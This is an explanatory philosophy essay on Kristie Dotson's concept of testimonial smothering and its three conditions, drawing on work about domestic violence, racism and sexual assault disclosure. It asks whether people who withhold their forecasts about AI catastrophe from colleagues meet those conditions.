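# Testimonial smothering: its three conditions, and whether withheld forecasts about AI can meet them

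## What testimonial smothering is

Testimonial smothering is a term from social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people get knowledge from one another. A speaker smothers her testimony when she cuts it short because her audience has shown itself unfit to receive it. The philosopher Kristie Dotson (2011) introduced the term in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* to help distinguish the ways members of oppressed groups are silenced. Warman (2021), in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*, uses it to explain why many women don't tell their doctors about violence at home, and Vince (2018), in *Testimonial Smothering and Pornography*, applies it to refusing sex and reporting assault. In cases like these, the speaker usually knows what she is keeping back, often because it happened to her. The exact requirements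 of the definition determine whether the term also fits claims that nobody can yet check, such as forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will or won't cause a catastrophe.

Dotson came to the subject through her own life. In an interview for The Feminist Wire's *Feminists We Love*, she recalls that her family became homeless when she was 15 and had to split up. She went to her father's house, her older sister went to their grandmother's, and her mother and baby sister lived in the car. She tried to tell people what the family needed, but they didn't know how to listen. Even when someone was willing to listen, she could tell they probably wouldn't understand, and eventually she stopped talking. She says some of her silence in that period was forced, some was coerced, and some was simply the best option.

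### Testimony and uptake

In epistemology, testimony means telling someone something so that they can learn it from you, in or out of court. A neighbour who mentions that the bus isn't running is giving testimony. *A Taxonomy of Testimonial Smothering* (Mohamed 2022) adopts the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's definition, on which a speaker testifies that something is so by any act of communication that she reasonably intends to convey it, at least partly through the act's content. This doesn't require words, so nodding when someone asks whether there's coffee left counts as testimony.

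Much of the philosophy of testimony is about the hearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a stranger who tells you that your favourite team won last night, when you have no idea whether he often speaks the truth and no good reason to doubt him. Reductionists say you are justified in believing him only if you have reasons to trust what he says that don't themselves come from testimony. Their opponents say you may trust him unless something counts against it. Testimonial smothering concerns the speaker, and an earlier stage, because a hearer can't assess testimony that nobody has given.

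Testimony needs what philosophers, following J. L. Austin, call uptake, which means that the hearer recognises what the speaker is saying and doing, as she meant it. Dotson builds on Jennifer Hornsby's version of the idea, reciprocity, which requires the audience to understand both the speaker's words and what she is doing with them. Suppose a builder tells a new colleague that a ladder is loose, and he laughs because he thinks she is teasing him. He has understood her words but not that she is warning him, so the exchange fails Hornsby's condition. If he instead recognises the warning, decides she's wrong, and climbs up anyway, he has given her uptake, because uptake doesn't require belief. In the same way, people who hear a forecast out and then reject it have still given it uptake.

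*Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker 2007) is about whether hearers believe speakers. Hearers have to judge how credible a speaker is, and they use stereotypes to do it. When prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than he otherwise would, the speaker suffers what Fricker calls a testimonial injustice, which wrongs her "in her capacity as a knower". The central example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. His lawyer shows that the attacker led with his left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker reads the jurors as sincerely disbelieving him. On this account, a mistake is not a testimonial injustice if nothing ethically bad lies behind it. Fricker imagines a philosopher who gives an ethicist's views on ethics too little weight because a website listed him under medical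 sciences. She has done him no testimonial injustice, even if her web search was careless.

### Quieting and smothering

Dotson is interested in speakers who, unlike Tom Robinson, don't get to give their evidence as evidence. She starts from the fact that speakers depend on hearers to understand them. She defines epistemic violence as a hearer's failure to meet that need because of pernicious ignorance. Pernicious ignorance is ignorance that follows from a predictable gap in what someone knows and that harms another person in the context at hand. Joly Chock and Matheson quote both definitions, from page 238 of her paper, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*. A hearer's failure can be "intentional or unintentional", so even a well-meaning hearer can commit epistemic violence.

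"Violence" is a strong word for that, and Joly Chock and Matheson say the idea is close to Fricker's broad notion of epistemic injustice. A more neutral label for both is "epistemic wrong", meaning a wrong done to someone as a person who knows, inquires or informs others.

Dotson distinguishes two forms of silencing, testimonial quieting and testimonial smothering. Testimonial quieting happens when an audience fails to identify a speaker as a knower, and so doesn't take what she says as testimony (p. 242). A scene that Fricker takes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley* illustrates this. Marge Sherwood says she suspects Tom Ripley of murdering her fiancé, and the fiancé's father answers that there is female intuition, and then there are facts. Her accusation is correct, but he treats it as a feeling.

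In testimonial smothering, the speaker cuts her own testimony before the audience has the chance to. Warman says that smothering results from anticipated quieting, meaning that the speaker keeps quiet because she expects her audience not to treat her as a knower. This is probably too narrow, because an audience can respect a speaker as a knower and still be unable to follow what she is telling them. Dotson's memory of the willing listener who wouldn't have understood looks like such a case. Mohamed puts the requirement more broadly, as the speaker's recognition that her testimony won't get uptake, whether because of a low opinion of her or for some other reason.

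### The definition and its three conditions

On page 244, in the passage that Warman quotes, Dotson defines testimonial smothering as "the truncating of one's own testimony" to ensure that it contains only content for which the audience "demonstrates testimonial competence". On the same page she gives three conditions:

1. The content of the testimony must be "unsafe and risky". The audience could easily fail to understand it, and the false beliefs that result could do harm.
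2. The audience must demonstrate to the speaker that it is testimonially incompetent with respect to this content. It can't understand the testimony, and it can't notice that it hasn't understood.
3. The incompetence must follow from pernicious ignorance, or appear to.

The three conditions largely describe the exchange from the speaker's point of view. The audience must demonstrate its incompetence *to her*, and the ignorance behind it need only *appear* pernicious. None of the conditions requires that what she withholds be true or that she know it.

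### The library encounter

Dotson illustrates the idea with a story from Cassandra Byers Harvin's 1996 article "Conversations I Can't Have", and Mohamed quotes Dotson's retelling (p. 247). In a public library, a white woman, "early-50s-looking", asks Harvin what she is working on. Harvin says she is researching "raising black sons in this society", and the woman promptly asks how that is any different from raising white sons. The question troubles Harvin because it suggests little awareness of racial struggles in the United States, and the woman's tone indicates that she thinks Harvin is "making something out of nothing". So Harvin politely pretends to be running out of time and leaves the conversation.

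The audience's incompetence is the easiest condition to find here. In Mohamed's view, the woman signals it through her question and her tone. The tone matters because someone who asked the same question out of curiosity would have shown that she knew she was missing something, and Harvin might have answered her. Harvin is the only witness to the tone. That wouldn't be enough for a formal complaint, but people rarely have more to go on in ordinary conversation.

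Finding pernicious ignorance in the story requires a guess about a stranger. Mohamed infers that the woman had probably never raised a Black child in the United States, so she was unlikely to know how it differs from raising a white one, or to realize that she didn't know. That makes her ignorance predictable from her position in society. In Mohamed's view, this ignorance harms Harvin because it leads the woman to doubt that Harvin's research could contain anything worth learning, and because it pushes Harvin into silence. The guess is plausible, and the words "or appear to follow from" allow for it, so Harvin doesn't have to establish the woman's biography before walking away.

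Of the three conditions, unsafe and risky content requires the most inference here, because Harvin never gets as far as describing her findings. Joly Chock and Matheson report Dotson's view that the conversation would have been harmful as well as fruitless. Harvin might have explained her research, only for the woman to dismiss it as special pleading and become more convinced that Black parents complain about nothing. Harvin's testimony would then have helped to produce a false and damaging belief.

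Joly Chock and Matheson conclude from the same account that smothering is epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, at least partly to leave them better informed or less misled. Courts do this when they keep a defendant's criminal record from jurors who would give it too much weight. A speaker who smothers her testimony likewise keeps a truth from people who would mishandle it, and Joly Chock and Matheson argue that she is permitted to. Such a speaker does decide what her audience hears, but the comparison fits the library example less well. In that story, Harvin wants to get away, and nothing suggests that she is trying to improve the woman's beliefs.

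### Whether all three conditions are necessary

Dotson writes that the content "must" be unsafe and risky, and she uses "must" for the other two circumstances as well. Mohamed accordingly calls all three necessary in the main text of the thesis. Warman more cautiously writes that cases of smothering "typically" occur where the three circumstances are present. He credits Vince with observing that it isn't clear whether they are necessary.

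In a footnote in the thesis, Mohamed takes a middle position, insisting that the hearers must signal their incompetence and that the content must be risky or harmful. Mohamed argues that smothering is always a form of epistemic violence, so a hearer must have done something to the speaker. Without a signal from the hearer, a speaker who stays off a subject may just want to avoid a quarrel. Pernicious ignorance is only the usual source of incompetence, so Mohamed would still be willing to call a case smothering if the incompetence came from somewhere else, perhaps from prejudice.

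This is hard to reconcile with Dotson's definitions. She defines epistemic violence as a failure *owing to pernicious ignorance*, so if all smothering is epistemic violence, the ignorance can't be optional. Mohamed might reply that prejudice is a kind of harmful ignorance. That is plausible, but it would mean that the prejudiced hearer satisfies the condition.

The strict reading therefore looks better, at least for the concept as Dotson built it. It is also safer to use on unfamiliar cases, because a silence that meets all three conditions counts as smothering on any reading. A silence without pernicious ignorance counts only on a looser reading, which makes it harder to distinguish a speaker whose audience has wronged her from one whose audience merely didn't understand.

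### Emptying, altering and echoing

"Truncating" suggests that the speaker drops the subject, and in Dotson's examples she does. Mohamed argues that the conditions leave room for speakers who go on talking about the subject and change what they say about it. The work is a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, so it has less standing than the published articles, but it fills a real gap. It distinguishes three ways of truncating:

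- **Emptying.** The speaker removes everything relevant to the topic. Harvin talks about the time and says nothing about raising sons.
- **Altering.** The speaker replaces what she would have said with something else on the same topic, which is compatible with it and which the audience can follow at least to a degree.
- **Echoing.** The speaker replaces what she would have said with something on the same topic that contradicts it.

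The example of altering comes from an essay by Leila Ahmed. In 1980 Ahmed attended a panel on women in Islam at the National Women's Studies Association conference in the United States. She kept interrupting the three Arab speakers from the audience because she thought they were understating the oppression of women in Islam. Two years later she wrote that she understood why. Americans already "knew", without having thought about it, that Muslims were backward and that Muslim women were extremely degraded. One American feminist had insisted to her at length that, according to Islam, women had no souls. A frank account of women's oppression would have reinforced these beliefs, so the panel gave a moderate one. Someone without Ahmed's background might well not have noticed the moderation. Altered testimony is hard to detect from outside because the speaker is still talking, stays on topic and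 says nothing she believes to be false.

For echoing, Mohamed borrows a case from Vince. Edina doesn't want to have sex with Franco, but she says yes because she has reason to suspect that he will turn violent or leave her if she refuses. Franco's incompetence comes from his belief in myths about rape, because of which he may not recognise a refusal. Mohamed also invents a case about Ali, an office worker who is the only non-white employee at his company. Ali thinks the monthly diversity workshop is there for show. The chief executive asks the staff what they truly think of it, then remarks that the company is becoming more inclusive. Most of them praise the workshop, and Ali agrees that the company is becoming more inclusive because he is afraid of losing his job.

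Echoing is the least secure of the three. It stretches the word "truncating", since the speaker adds a claim she rejects. Ali's case has a further weakness, because his chief executive might understand the complaint perfectly and fire him in retaliation. Mohamed finds the incompetence in the staff's belief that a monthly workshop makes a company inclusive, but people can hold a mistaken view and still understand someone who rejects it. Edina's case is stronger on this point, because the hearer's false beliefs directly affect whether he can understand a "no".

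### Ana and Ben

Most of the speakers discussed so far withheld something they were in a position to know. Warman describes the archetypal case as one in which a person withholds something they *know*. Harvin had done the research, and the women on Ahmed's panel were talking about societies they came from. A forecast about AI, by contrast, is speculative. Nobody can now verify it, and informed people disagree about it. People who make such forecasts often have a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, rather than a firm conviction.

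In an invented example, Ana is a junior engineer at an AI company. She puts the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe at 10%, but tells her colleagues only that testing needs work. Ben works at an AI safety organisation. He puts the same probability below 0.1%, but tells his colleagues only that the future is uncertain. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and neither can prove the other wrong today.

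Both of them do what the women on Ahmed's panel did. Ana's remark about testing is compatible with her 10%, and Ben's remark about uncertainty is compatible with his 0.1%. Their colleagues could listen to either of them for a year without guessing the number. (If Ana said that she saw nothing to worry about, she would be closer to Ali.)

Whether Ana or Ben is smothering testimony depends on details this sketch leaves out. Ana's colleagues may have shown her that they treat any talk of catastrophe as a joke, or they may have listened carefully to someone else's 10% and disagreed. Ben's colleagues may take a low number as proof that a person hasn't grasped the problem, or they may be eager to hear his reasons. Ana might be worried about a promotion, and Ben might just dislike arguments. The cases are deliberately symmetrical, so anyone who counts one silence as smothering and the other as tact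 has to point to a difference in how the colleagues behave or in what supports the forecasts, and can't appeal to which forecast is gloomier.

Truth is not among Dotson's three conditions, but the related concepts rely heavily on the idea of knowledge: quieting is a failure to recognise a speaker as a knower, and Fricker's injustice wrongs a person in her capacity as one. Ana and Ben may both be honest and careful, but neither knows what AI will do. If one of them withheld a forecast because colleagues could not take it in, and the forecast later turned out to be badly wrong, it is unclear whether those colleagues had wronged the speaker or whether there had been nothing to smother.

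## Unsafe and risky content

Dotson's first condition is that the testimony the speaker withholds must be "unsafe and risky". Dotson defines the two words separately (p. 244), although in everyday English they mean nearly the same thing and both suggest danger to the speaker. Unsafe testimony is testimony that "an audience can easily fail to find fully intelligible". Testimony is risky if it might leave the audience with false beliefs that "can cause" harm, whether material, political or social.

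Testimony can be unsafe without being risky. A man who explains the offside rule to a bored relative will probably not be understood, but nobody will be harmed. Testimony that is risky but not unsafe is harder to find, because the harm Dotson has in mind comes from the failure to understand. Joly Chock and Matheson read her this way. So does Warman, though he says the resulting beliefs are *likely* to have harmful consequences, which is slightly stricter than Dotson's "can cause". Vince describes the condition more loosely, as covering cases where giving the testimony may have harmful consequences. Taken literally, that would include telling an armed robber that you recognise him, even though he would understand you.

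Warman also describes testimony as unsafe and risky *for a given hearer*, which is helpful because the same sentence can be harmless or dangerous depending on who hears it.

### Violence at home and the stereotype

Dotson takes her main example from a 1991 article by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Some women of colour in the United States say nothing about violence at home because listeners may treat what they say as proof that Black men are violent. Dotson attributes this worry to "some, though certainly not all" African Americans. Crenshaw adds that white Americans haven't come to terms with the violence in their own homes either, but that race gives people of colour a further reason to keep quiet.

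Suppose a Black woman tells a colleague that her husband hit her, and the colleague concludes that this is what Black men are like. One could say that he understood her testimony and then drew a bad inference from it, since he knows what "hit" means and who hit whom. But Warman thinks Dotson uses "misunderstand" in a broad sense, taken from Hornsby's requirement that a hearer grasp what the speaker is doing with her words. The woman was talking about her husband, and perhaps asking for help, but her colleague treated her as a witness for a claim about Black men that she never made. Warman compares this to the worry about becoming a spokesperson, and imagines a Muslim student who doesn't mention her religion in class because she would then have to speak for all Muslims for the rest of the semester.

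McWilliams, in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, describes the philosopher Andrew Peet's idea of interpretive injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to misinterpret what a speaker meant. Peet cites evidence that judgments about a speaker's social identity affect how people process meaning. If he is right, mishearing and misinferring may be hard to separate in practice. But Dotson's example still works only if "misunderstanding" is taken in the broad sense.

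The harm in this example falls on a whole community, including the speaker and people who took no part in the conversation. Staying silent also harms her, since nobody can help with violence they haven't heard about. Crenshaw says people of colour must weigh the danger of reinforcing "distorted public perceptions" against the need to deal with problems in their communities. So a speaker can meet Dotson's condition without being afraid for herself, and someone with a forecast might likewise keep quiet to protect colleagues or the public.

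### From false beliefs to harmful acts

Dotson's definition of "risky" mentions only the hearer's false beliefs. Warman proposes adding the hearer's actions and attitudes such as contempt. He draws on interviews with abused women that McCauley and colleagues published in 1998. One woman compared going to hospital about domestic violence to going to a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, because "you feel like the doctors look at you like you're dirty". Warman suggests that such a patient may expect doctors to feel contempt for her because they mistakenly judge that she became a victim by failing to live up to some standard.

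Other women feared the consequences of disclosing violence. A third of those interviewed said fear of repercussions from their abusers had stopped them from telling a healthcare practitioner. Some mothers worried that doctors would examine their children for sexual abuse. In a separate study in the US Midwest, fear of deportation kept some immigrant women away from support organisations. Some practitioners avoid asking about violence out of a similar fear. They think the question will open "Pandora's box" and set off a chain of bad consequences for the patient, which they often have little power to stop.

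If Warman's proposal covers only the acts that follow from a misunderstanding, it is easy to accept, and Dotson may already be committed to it. Her account includes material harm, and false beliefs mostly cause material harm when people act on them. For example, a nurse might wrongly decide that a patient provoked her husband and send her home to him.

Several of Warman's cases go further than this. A doctor who examines the children may have fully understood their mother. An abuser who beats a woman for talking has understood what she did, and he wasn't her audience. Warman acknowledges in a note "a subtle difference" between these situations and smothering as Dotson presents it, but says this is no problem for his view. The difference seems more than subtle. If a harmful act counts whether or not anyone misunderstood, then "unsafe" adds nothing to the condition. It is better to include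 harmful acts only when they come from a failure to understand.

### Misunderstood or punished

People who keep quiet about something dangerous often expect their audience to understand them. Vince reports a study by Linda Belden, who recorded women's calls to a crisis line over two years. The most common reason the women gave for not going to the police was fear of retaliation and of the police themselves. Next came fear that their families would find out, then fear that people would disbelieve or blame them, and then fear of violence from a partner. Only the fear of disbelief and blame looks much like a fear of being misunderstood, and even that is an imperfect match, because someone who thinks a woman is lying has usually understood what she said. Vince also cites a later study of 958 people who had used a sexual assault service, which found that fear of disbelief was the main reason for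 not reporting. Which kind of fear is more common evidently varies between groups.

McWilliams (2024), in *Testimonial Withdrawal and The Ontology of Testimonial Injustice*, gives silence that comes from the danger of punishment a separate name, testimonial withdrawal. It happens when a would-be speaker stays silent because she knows or reasonably expects that speaking carries a practical risk, given her unjust marginalisation. McWilliams deliberately focuses on how audiences react to a speaker rather than on whether they hear, understand or believe her. She argues that these reactions can also be a source of epistemic violence, and that Dotson's umbrella concept should expand to include them.

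Lee (2021) draws a similar distinction in *Anticipatory Epistemic Injustice*. The concept covers the wrongs people suffer when they hold back or reshape testimony because they expect trouble if they give it. Lee allows that it can overlap with smothering, for instance when a woman doesn't report a rape because she expects disbelief or "social recrimination". In other cases, no hearer is incompetent. Someone may put off coming out as gay for fear of a backlash, then find that the people she was afraid to tell are kind and understand her well.

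Harm to someone's career therefore doesn't satisfy Dotson's condition by itself. Suppose Ana, the engineer who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, has a manager who knows exactly what that number means. He thinks such talk is bad for the company and would pass her over for promotion if she mentioned it. Ana has a good reason to stay quiet, but he wouldn't misunderstand her. A different manager might hear "10%" as an accusation that everyone in the building is knowingly building a weapon, conclude that Ana was disloyal, and pass her over for that. This second case meets the condition because Ana would lose the promotion over a false belief that came from a misunderstanding.

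One way to tell such cases apart is to ask whether the speaker would still be punished if the hearer understood them completely. Ben, who works at an AI safety organisation and puts the probability below 0.1%, can ask this about his director. The director may think that anyone with such a low estimate wants to close the organisation, in which case an explanation might save Ben's job. Or the director may understand Ben's view and prefer to employ people who are more worried.

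Firing someone for an honest estimate may well be worse than misunderstanding it, but the two wrongs need different remedies. A rule against retaliation will protect Ana from a hostile manager but will do little to help her if her manager is confused. McWilliams's term may not cover Ana either, because it requires that the risk come from unjust marginalisation, and a lost promotion doesn't establish that.

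Ana may worry both that her colleagues would misunderstand her and that speaking up would hurt her chance of promotion. Dotson defines smothering as truncating one's testimony *in order to* leave only what the audience can competently receive. So if Ana's colleagues would misunderstand her, but she keeps quiet purely for the sake of the promotion, she isn't smothering her testimony, even though it is unsafe and risky.

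### How a probability can be unsafe

Listeners can easily misunderstand a probability. Suppose Ana tells her colleagues that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and they hear that one will happen. They have missed how confident she was, which is most of the content of a forecast. If no catastrophe occurs, which Ana thinks is 90% likely, they will think she was wrong and may stop listening to anyone who gives a similar number. Others may act on the supposed certainty straight away, by leaving their jobs or backing some drastic measure that a 10% risk wouldn't justify.

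Suppose Ben says a catastrophe is "very unlikely" and his colleagues hear "no precautions are needed", which he didn't say. Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on its cost and the size of the loss as well as the probability. If a precaution costs C and completely removes a probability p of a loss L, it pays for itself on average when p × L is greater than C. If Ben's probability is 0.05%, the precaution is worth taking when the loss is more than 2,000 times its cost. Many people insure their houses against fires they think very unlikely, and Ben may want precautions against an AI catastrophe for the same reason. If his colleagues cancel a cheap safety test because of his remark, his testimony will have contributed to a decision he would have opposed.

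Both forecasts can therefore be unsafe in Dotson's sense, but it is harder to say whether they are risky, because her definition requires the hearer to form a *false* belief. The domestic violence example meets this requirement because the stereotype is false. Nobody yet knows whether "it will happen" is false. If the catastrophe comes, Ana's colleagues will have formed a true belief about the future by misunderstanding what she said. Likewise, "no precautions are needed" may prove correct for reasons unrelated to Ben.

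The condition can still apply, because the hearers have other beliefs that are already false. Ana's colleagues think she is certain, and Ben's think he has advised them against precautions. Each group may also think the evidence supports much more than the speaker claimed. These mistakes don't depend on how the future goes, and they can do harm in the meantime. For a forecast, the relevant false belief will therefore usually be about the speaker or the evidence. A person who wants to show that her forecast was risky should be able to say what harm that belief would do.

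The word "easily" in Dotson's definition also excludes many cases. An actuary is unlikely to hear "10%" as "it will happen", so Ana's testimony isn't unsafe for him. With a less numerate audience, she could add that she thinks it will probably be fine. If that sentence would prevent the misunderstanding, it is hard to maintain that her colleagues could easily fail to understand the full testimony, and she would do better to add it than to withhold the number. The women in Crenshaw's example can't solve the problem so simply, because a listener who already believes the stereotype can agree that not all Black men are violent and still believe it. Forecasts are more like that example when the audience hears every qualification as evasion, which is a matter of how hearers show their incompetence.

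### Whether a smothered speaker is a paternalist

Joly Chock and Matheson classify smothering as epistemic paternalism because a speaker who keeps quiet to prevent a false belief is, in a way, managing what her audience believes. They take their three conditions for paternalism (interference, non-consultation and improvement) from the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, and argue that the smothering speaker meets them all. She withholds information that would have affected what her hearers believe, judges their fitness for the conversation without asking them, and protects them from an error by staying silent.

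The conditions about interference and consultation are very easy to meet. A woman who doesn't mention her marriage controls only what she says herself, unlike a judge who excludes evidence and so controls what the jury hears. If her silence counts as interfering in other people's inquiry, so does almost any silence on a subject that interests them, and hardly anyone asks permission to be silent. Whether a silence meets all the conditions therefore depends mostly on the speaker's aim.

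Joly Chock and Matheson concede that in the domestic violence example the silence is primarily about protecting the image of Black men. They reply that improving the audience's beliefs is the means of protecting that image, and that this is enough as long as it is part of the speaker's reason for staying silent. The reply works for that example, because a woman who wants her listeners not to think worse of Black men does want them to avoid a false belief. It doesn't work for a speaker who only wants to keep her job or, like Harvin, to get away, even if her silence leaves her audience with fewer false beliefs.

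A smothering speaker can be both coerced and, in a limited way, paternalistic. Dotson treats smothering as something the audience forces on the speaker, and Joly Chock and Matheson themselves call it "coerced self-silencing", whereas paternalists usually have some power over others, as judges and parents do. The two descriptions are compatible because coercion limits a person's options without dictating her reasons for choosing among them. A bank clerk who hands over the money so that the robber won't frighten the customers is coerced, but she also acts for the customers' sake. Coercion does remove much of what people dislike about paternalism, which is that one person puts her own judgment in place of another's when she could have left the matter to them. The smothering speaker has to choose between saying something her audience would distort and saying nothing because her audience left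 her only those options, not because she set out to direct their inquiry.

Joly Chock and Matheson also argue that her paternalism is permissible because it meets two further conditions that Ahlstrom-Vij considers jointly sufficient. Her epistemic reasons must not conflict with her other reasons, and her evidence must make it highly likely that everyone affected will benefit epistemically. But Crenshaw describes a conflict. People of colour have to *weigh* the danger of feeding a stereotype against the need to deal with violence, and an abused woman who says nothing may go without help. The claim about benefits is also doubtful, since listeners who avoid a false belief also miss the true belief that this woman is in danger. Joly Chock and Matheson say that the reasons align "in many cases", and they note that an act can be permissible without meeting either condition. Their conclusion is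 therefore not refuted, but it has less support than they suggest.

The conclusion doesn't really depend on the paternalism. *On Silence*, a paper about students who refrain from speaking, quotes the political philosopher John Horton's view that a person has a right to remain silent "unless there is a specific reason" why silence would be wrong. A woman whose listeners would use her words against her community can rely on that right without claiming that her silence benefits her listeners.

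Paternalism better describes a different kind of silence, in which the person who withholds is at fault. Carmona (2022), in *Engaging Epistemically with the Other*, illustrates "testimonial void" with Marge Sherwood from *The Talented Mr Ripley*. The people around Marge wrong her by keeping facts from her because they assume she needs protection. An AI company that hid a 10% estimate because it assumed the public would panic would be treating the public in much the same way, as would a safety organisation that hid a 0.1% estimate because it assumed people would stop caring. Neither could call its silence smothering just because the public might have misunderstood the number.

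## The hearer's incompetence

Even unsafe and risky testimony does no harm if the hearer can handle it, so Dotson's second condition concerns the hearer's testimonial incompetence. As Warman explains it, a competent hearer must at least be able to understand what he hears, and to recognise when he doesn't understand it or isn't likely to.

Dotson's example is a lecture on theoretical physics (p. 245). A competent listener without training in physics understands some of it and can tell which parts he hasn't understood. He may ask a question or tell his friends that he got lost halfway through. Another listener might follow just as much but tell his family that physicists have proved that thoughts can move objects, without suspecting that he misunderstood anything. If the lecturer overheard him, she might reasonably leave that topic out next time.

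The second skill matters because hearers often lack the knowledge to understand what they are told. Someone who knows he hasn't understood is fairly safe to talk to, because he won't act on a mistaken version of what he heard. Competence also depends on the subject, so the lecturer herself might be the wrong person to tell about violence at home.

### Disbelief and disagreement

Uptake doesn't require belief, so a competent hearer can reject what he hears. Suppose Ana, the engineer, tells a colleague her estimate of 10%, and he replies that she has given too much weight to one survey and that he would say 1%. He has understood the number and her grounds for it. If Ben gives his figure of less than 0.1% and a colleague objects that he has ignored how fast the systems are improving, she has understood him too. If Ana and Ben then drop the subject because arguing is tiring, that isn't testimonial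 smothering.

The reason a hearer gives for disbelief sometimes shows that he has misunderstood the speaker. "You can't really think that, you're still paying into your pension" is a bad objection to Ana because she thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, which gives her good reason to save. Asking Ben "Then why do you work here?" is also a bad objection if it assumes that nobody would work on a risk that small.

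Warman blurs this distinction slightly. In his archetypal case, the speaker reasonably believes that her testimony will be "refused outright or misunderstood" in a harmful way. If "refused" means that the hearer considers the testimony and rejects it, the definition is too broad. The definition makes better sense if "refused" means that he won't listen at all, because refusing to listen is different from disagreeing. Dotson does mention audiences that are "unwilling or unable" to give uptake, in a passage that Lee quotes (p. 244).

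### What counts as demonstrating incompetence

Dotson's use of "demonstrate" is not fully consistent. In her definition of smothering, the speaker keeps only the content for which her audience "demonstrates testimonial competence". Under her second condition, the audience must demonstrate *in*competence. A stranger on a train who hasn't spoken has demonstrated neither, so a speaker who withholds testimony from him could fit the definition without meeting the second condition.

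Warman recognizes that the stricter wording is meant to exclude speakers whose doubts about their hearers are unreasonable, but he thinks it excludes too much. Following an unpublished manuscript by N. Beecroft, he argues that speakers can reasonably expect incompetence before a hearer has shown it, either because of unjust ideas in the surrounding culture or because of who the hearer is. On this amended version, a hearer can smother testimony merely by failing to show his competence to receive it.

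Dotson's text may already contain the amendment. Goetze, in *Anticipation, Smothering, and Education*, quotes her describing incompetence as a failure "to demonstrate to the speaker" that the hearer will find her testimony "accurately intelligible" (p. 245). By that description, a hearer who gives no sign of understanding is already incompetent.

Without limits, though, the amendment would make a silent stranger on a train responsible for everything his fellow passengers don't tell him. Mohamed requires a signal from the hearer largely for this reason. Warman restricts the amendment to unsafe and risky testimony and to reasonable expectations, which helps. Expectations based on a hearer's social identity remain awkward, because the speaker judges him by his group before he has spoken, and this may be unfair to him even when the expectations are reasonable.

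A workable reading falls between the two. The speaker needs evidence of incompetence, but it can come from the setting or from earlier hearers as well as from the person in front of her. Lee quotes the writer Joanne Limburg, who is autistic and often hears replies such as "But you make eye contact" when she says so. Even with a new person who has said nothing of the kind, Limburg has better grounds for caution than someone who has never tried to explain the subject. A hearer should also be able to overturn the evidence by showing that he does understand.

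### Patients who don't tell their doctors

Warman tests the amended condition on women who have experienced domestic violence. By the estimates he cites, about two-thirds of them don't disclose it in clinical settings, and more recent research suggests that practitioners identify only 5% of patients with such a history. Most of these women have never seen a doctor misunderstand a disclosure, so on the strict reading few of them would count as smothering their testimony.

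His best evidence that they are waiting for reassurance comes from the interviews by McCauley and colleagues. Half of the women said that posters or brochures about domestic violence were enough to reassure them that they could disclose it. A poster shows that the clinic expects the subject to come up, though not that a particular doctor will understand. The effect of such a small signal suggests that many patients start out assuming the subject is unwelcome but readily give up that assumption. Warman also suggests that patients may take a practitioner's reluctance to ask as a sign that they shouldn't tell.

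Some practitioners hold beliefs that could lead them to misjudge a patient. In a 1998 study of 275 nurses, 92% said that middle- and upper-class women were unlikely to experience domestic violence. A nurse in another study said she looked at whether the patient was "shy and quiet" and whether the person with her was dominating. This method will miss a confident patient with a charming husband, and it gives the nurse no way to tell that she has missed anyone. Warman connects such beliefs with the criminologist Nils Christie's idea of the "ideal victim", the kind of person others most readily recognize as a victim.

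But failing to suspect violence is different from failing to understand a patient who reports it. A nurse who looks for shy women might still understand a confident woman who said that her husband hit her. The stereotype would make the nurse an incompetent hearer only if it distorted what she heard, perhaps by making her think that the patient was exaggerating an ordinary argument. It may well do that, but the survey of nurses doesn't show it.

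Warman also cites a systematic review in which 68.2% of the articles named factors such as a lack of knowledge or training as barriers to screening patients for violence. He suggests this shows that a significant proportion of practitioners avoid screening because they lack the relevant competence. But the figure is a share of articles, so it doesn't show how many practitioners are affected. Practitioners who say they lack training have also noticed their own limits, which is the second of Dotson's skills. A doctor who tells a patient "I don't know much about this, but I'd like to find someone who does" is not testimonially incompetent.

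Warman presents smothering as the best explanation of why most of these patients stay silent, but there are other strong explanations, including the fear of abusers that some of them reported. He also acknowledges research suggesting that some women don't recognise what is happening to them as abuse, and cautions that his evidence comes mainly from the United States and Britain. Smothering probably explains some of the silence, but the figures don't show that it explains most of it.

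### Expecting to be understood

If a reasonable expectation of incompetence is enough, smothering becomes harder to distinguish from other kinds of silence in which people expect trouble. Lee wants to keep anticipatory epistemic injustice separate because its victims may face no incompetent hearer. One of Lee's examples is people who don't report religious experiences because they fear stigma, whether or not anyone would stigmatise them. Another comes from interviews with survivors of rape and incest, who tended to blame themselves for what had happened, perhaps because this let them feel some control over it. The interviewers had asked for these women's accounts and were willing to hear them. Lee thinks the women's loss of trust in themselves distorted the accounts.

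In *On Anticipatory-Epistemic Injustice and the Distinctness of Epistemic-Injustice Phenomena*, Bayruns García (2021) replies that Lee's phenomenon "may not be distinct" from smothering. According to Goetze's account of the argument, both phenomena arise because the structure of society makes audiences less likely to receive some people's testimony properly. In both, the speaker withholds or truncates what she would have said, and the harms are similar. This is so even when the hearer is competent, because the social context can still lead the speaker to think the hearer is probably incompetent, and Dotson never requires the speaker's judgement to be accurate.

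This works well for the religious speaker, who may have good reason to expect that hearers won't understand and still be wrong. It works less well for the women in the interviews. A smothering speaker fits her testimony to what she thinks her audience can receive. These women apparently believed the self-blaming version themselves, so they weren't doing that.

Goetze offers a cleaner counterexample. A survivor of sexual assault told West Coast LEAF, a Canadian legal organisation, that an apology from the man who assaulted her would have been enough. She didn't want to be the one to put another man of colour behind bars. Goetze uses her to illustrate a survivor who expects her audience to believe her and to understand her perfectly. She fears what the courts will do next, both to him and to her, since she might spend years reliving the assault in legal proceedings. Goetze calls this a *procedural*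 incompetence in the justice system. The survivor's hearers can start these proceedings only if they understand her.

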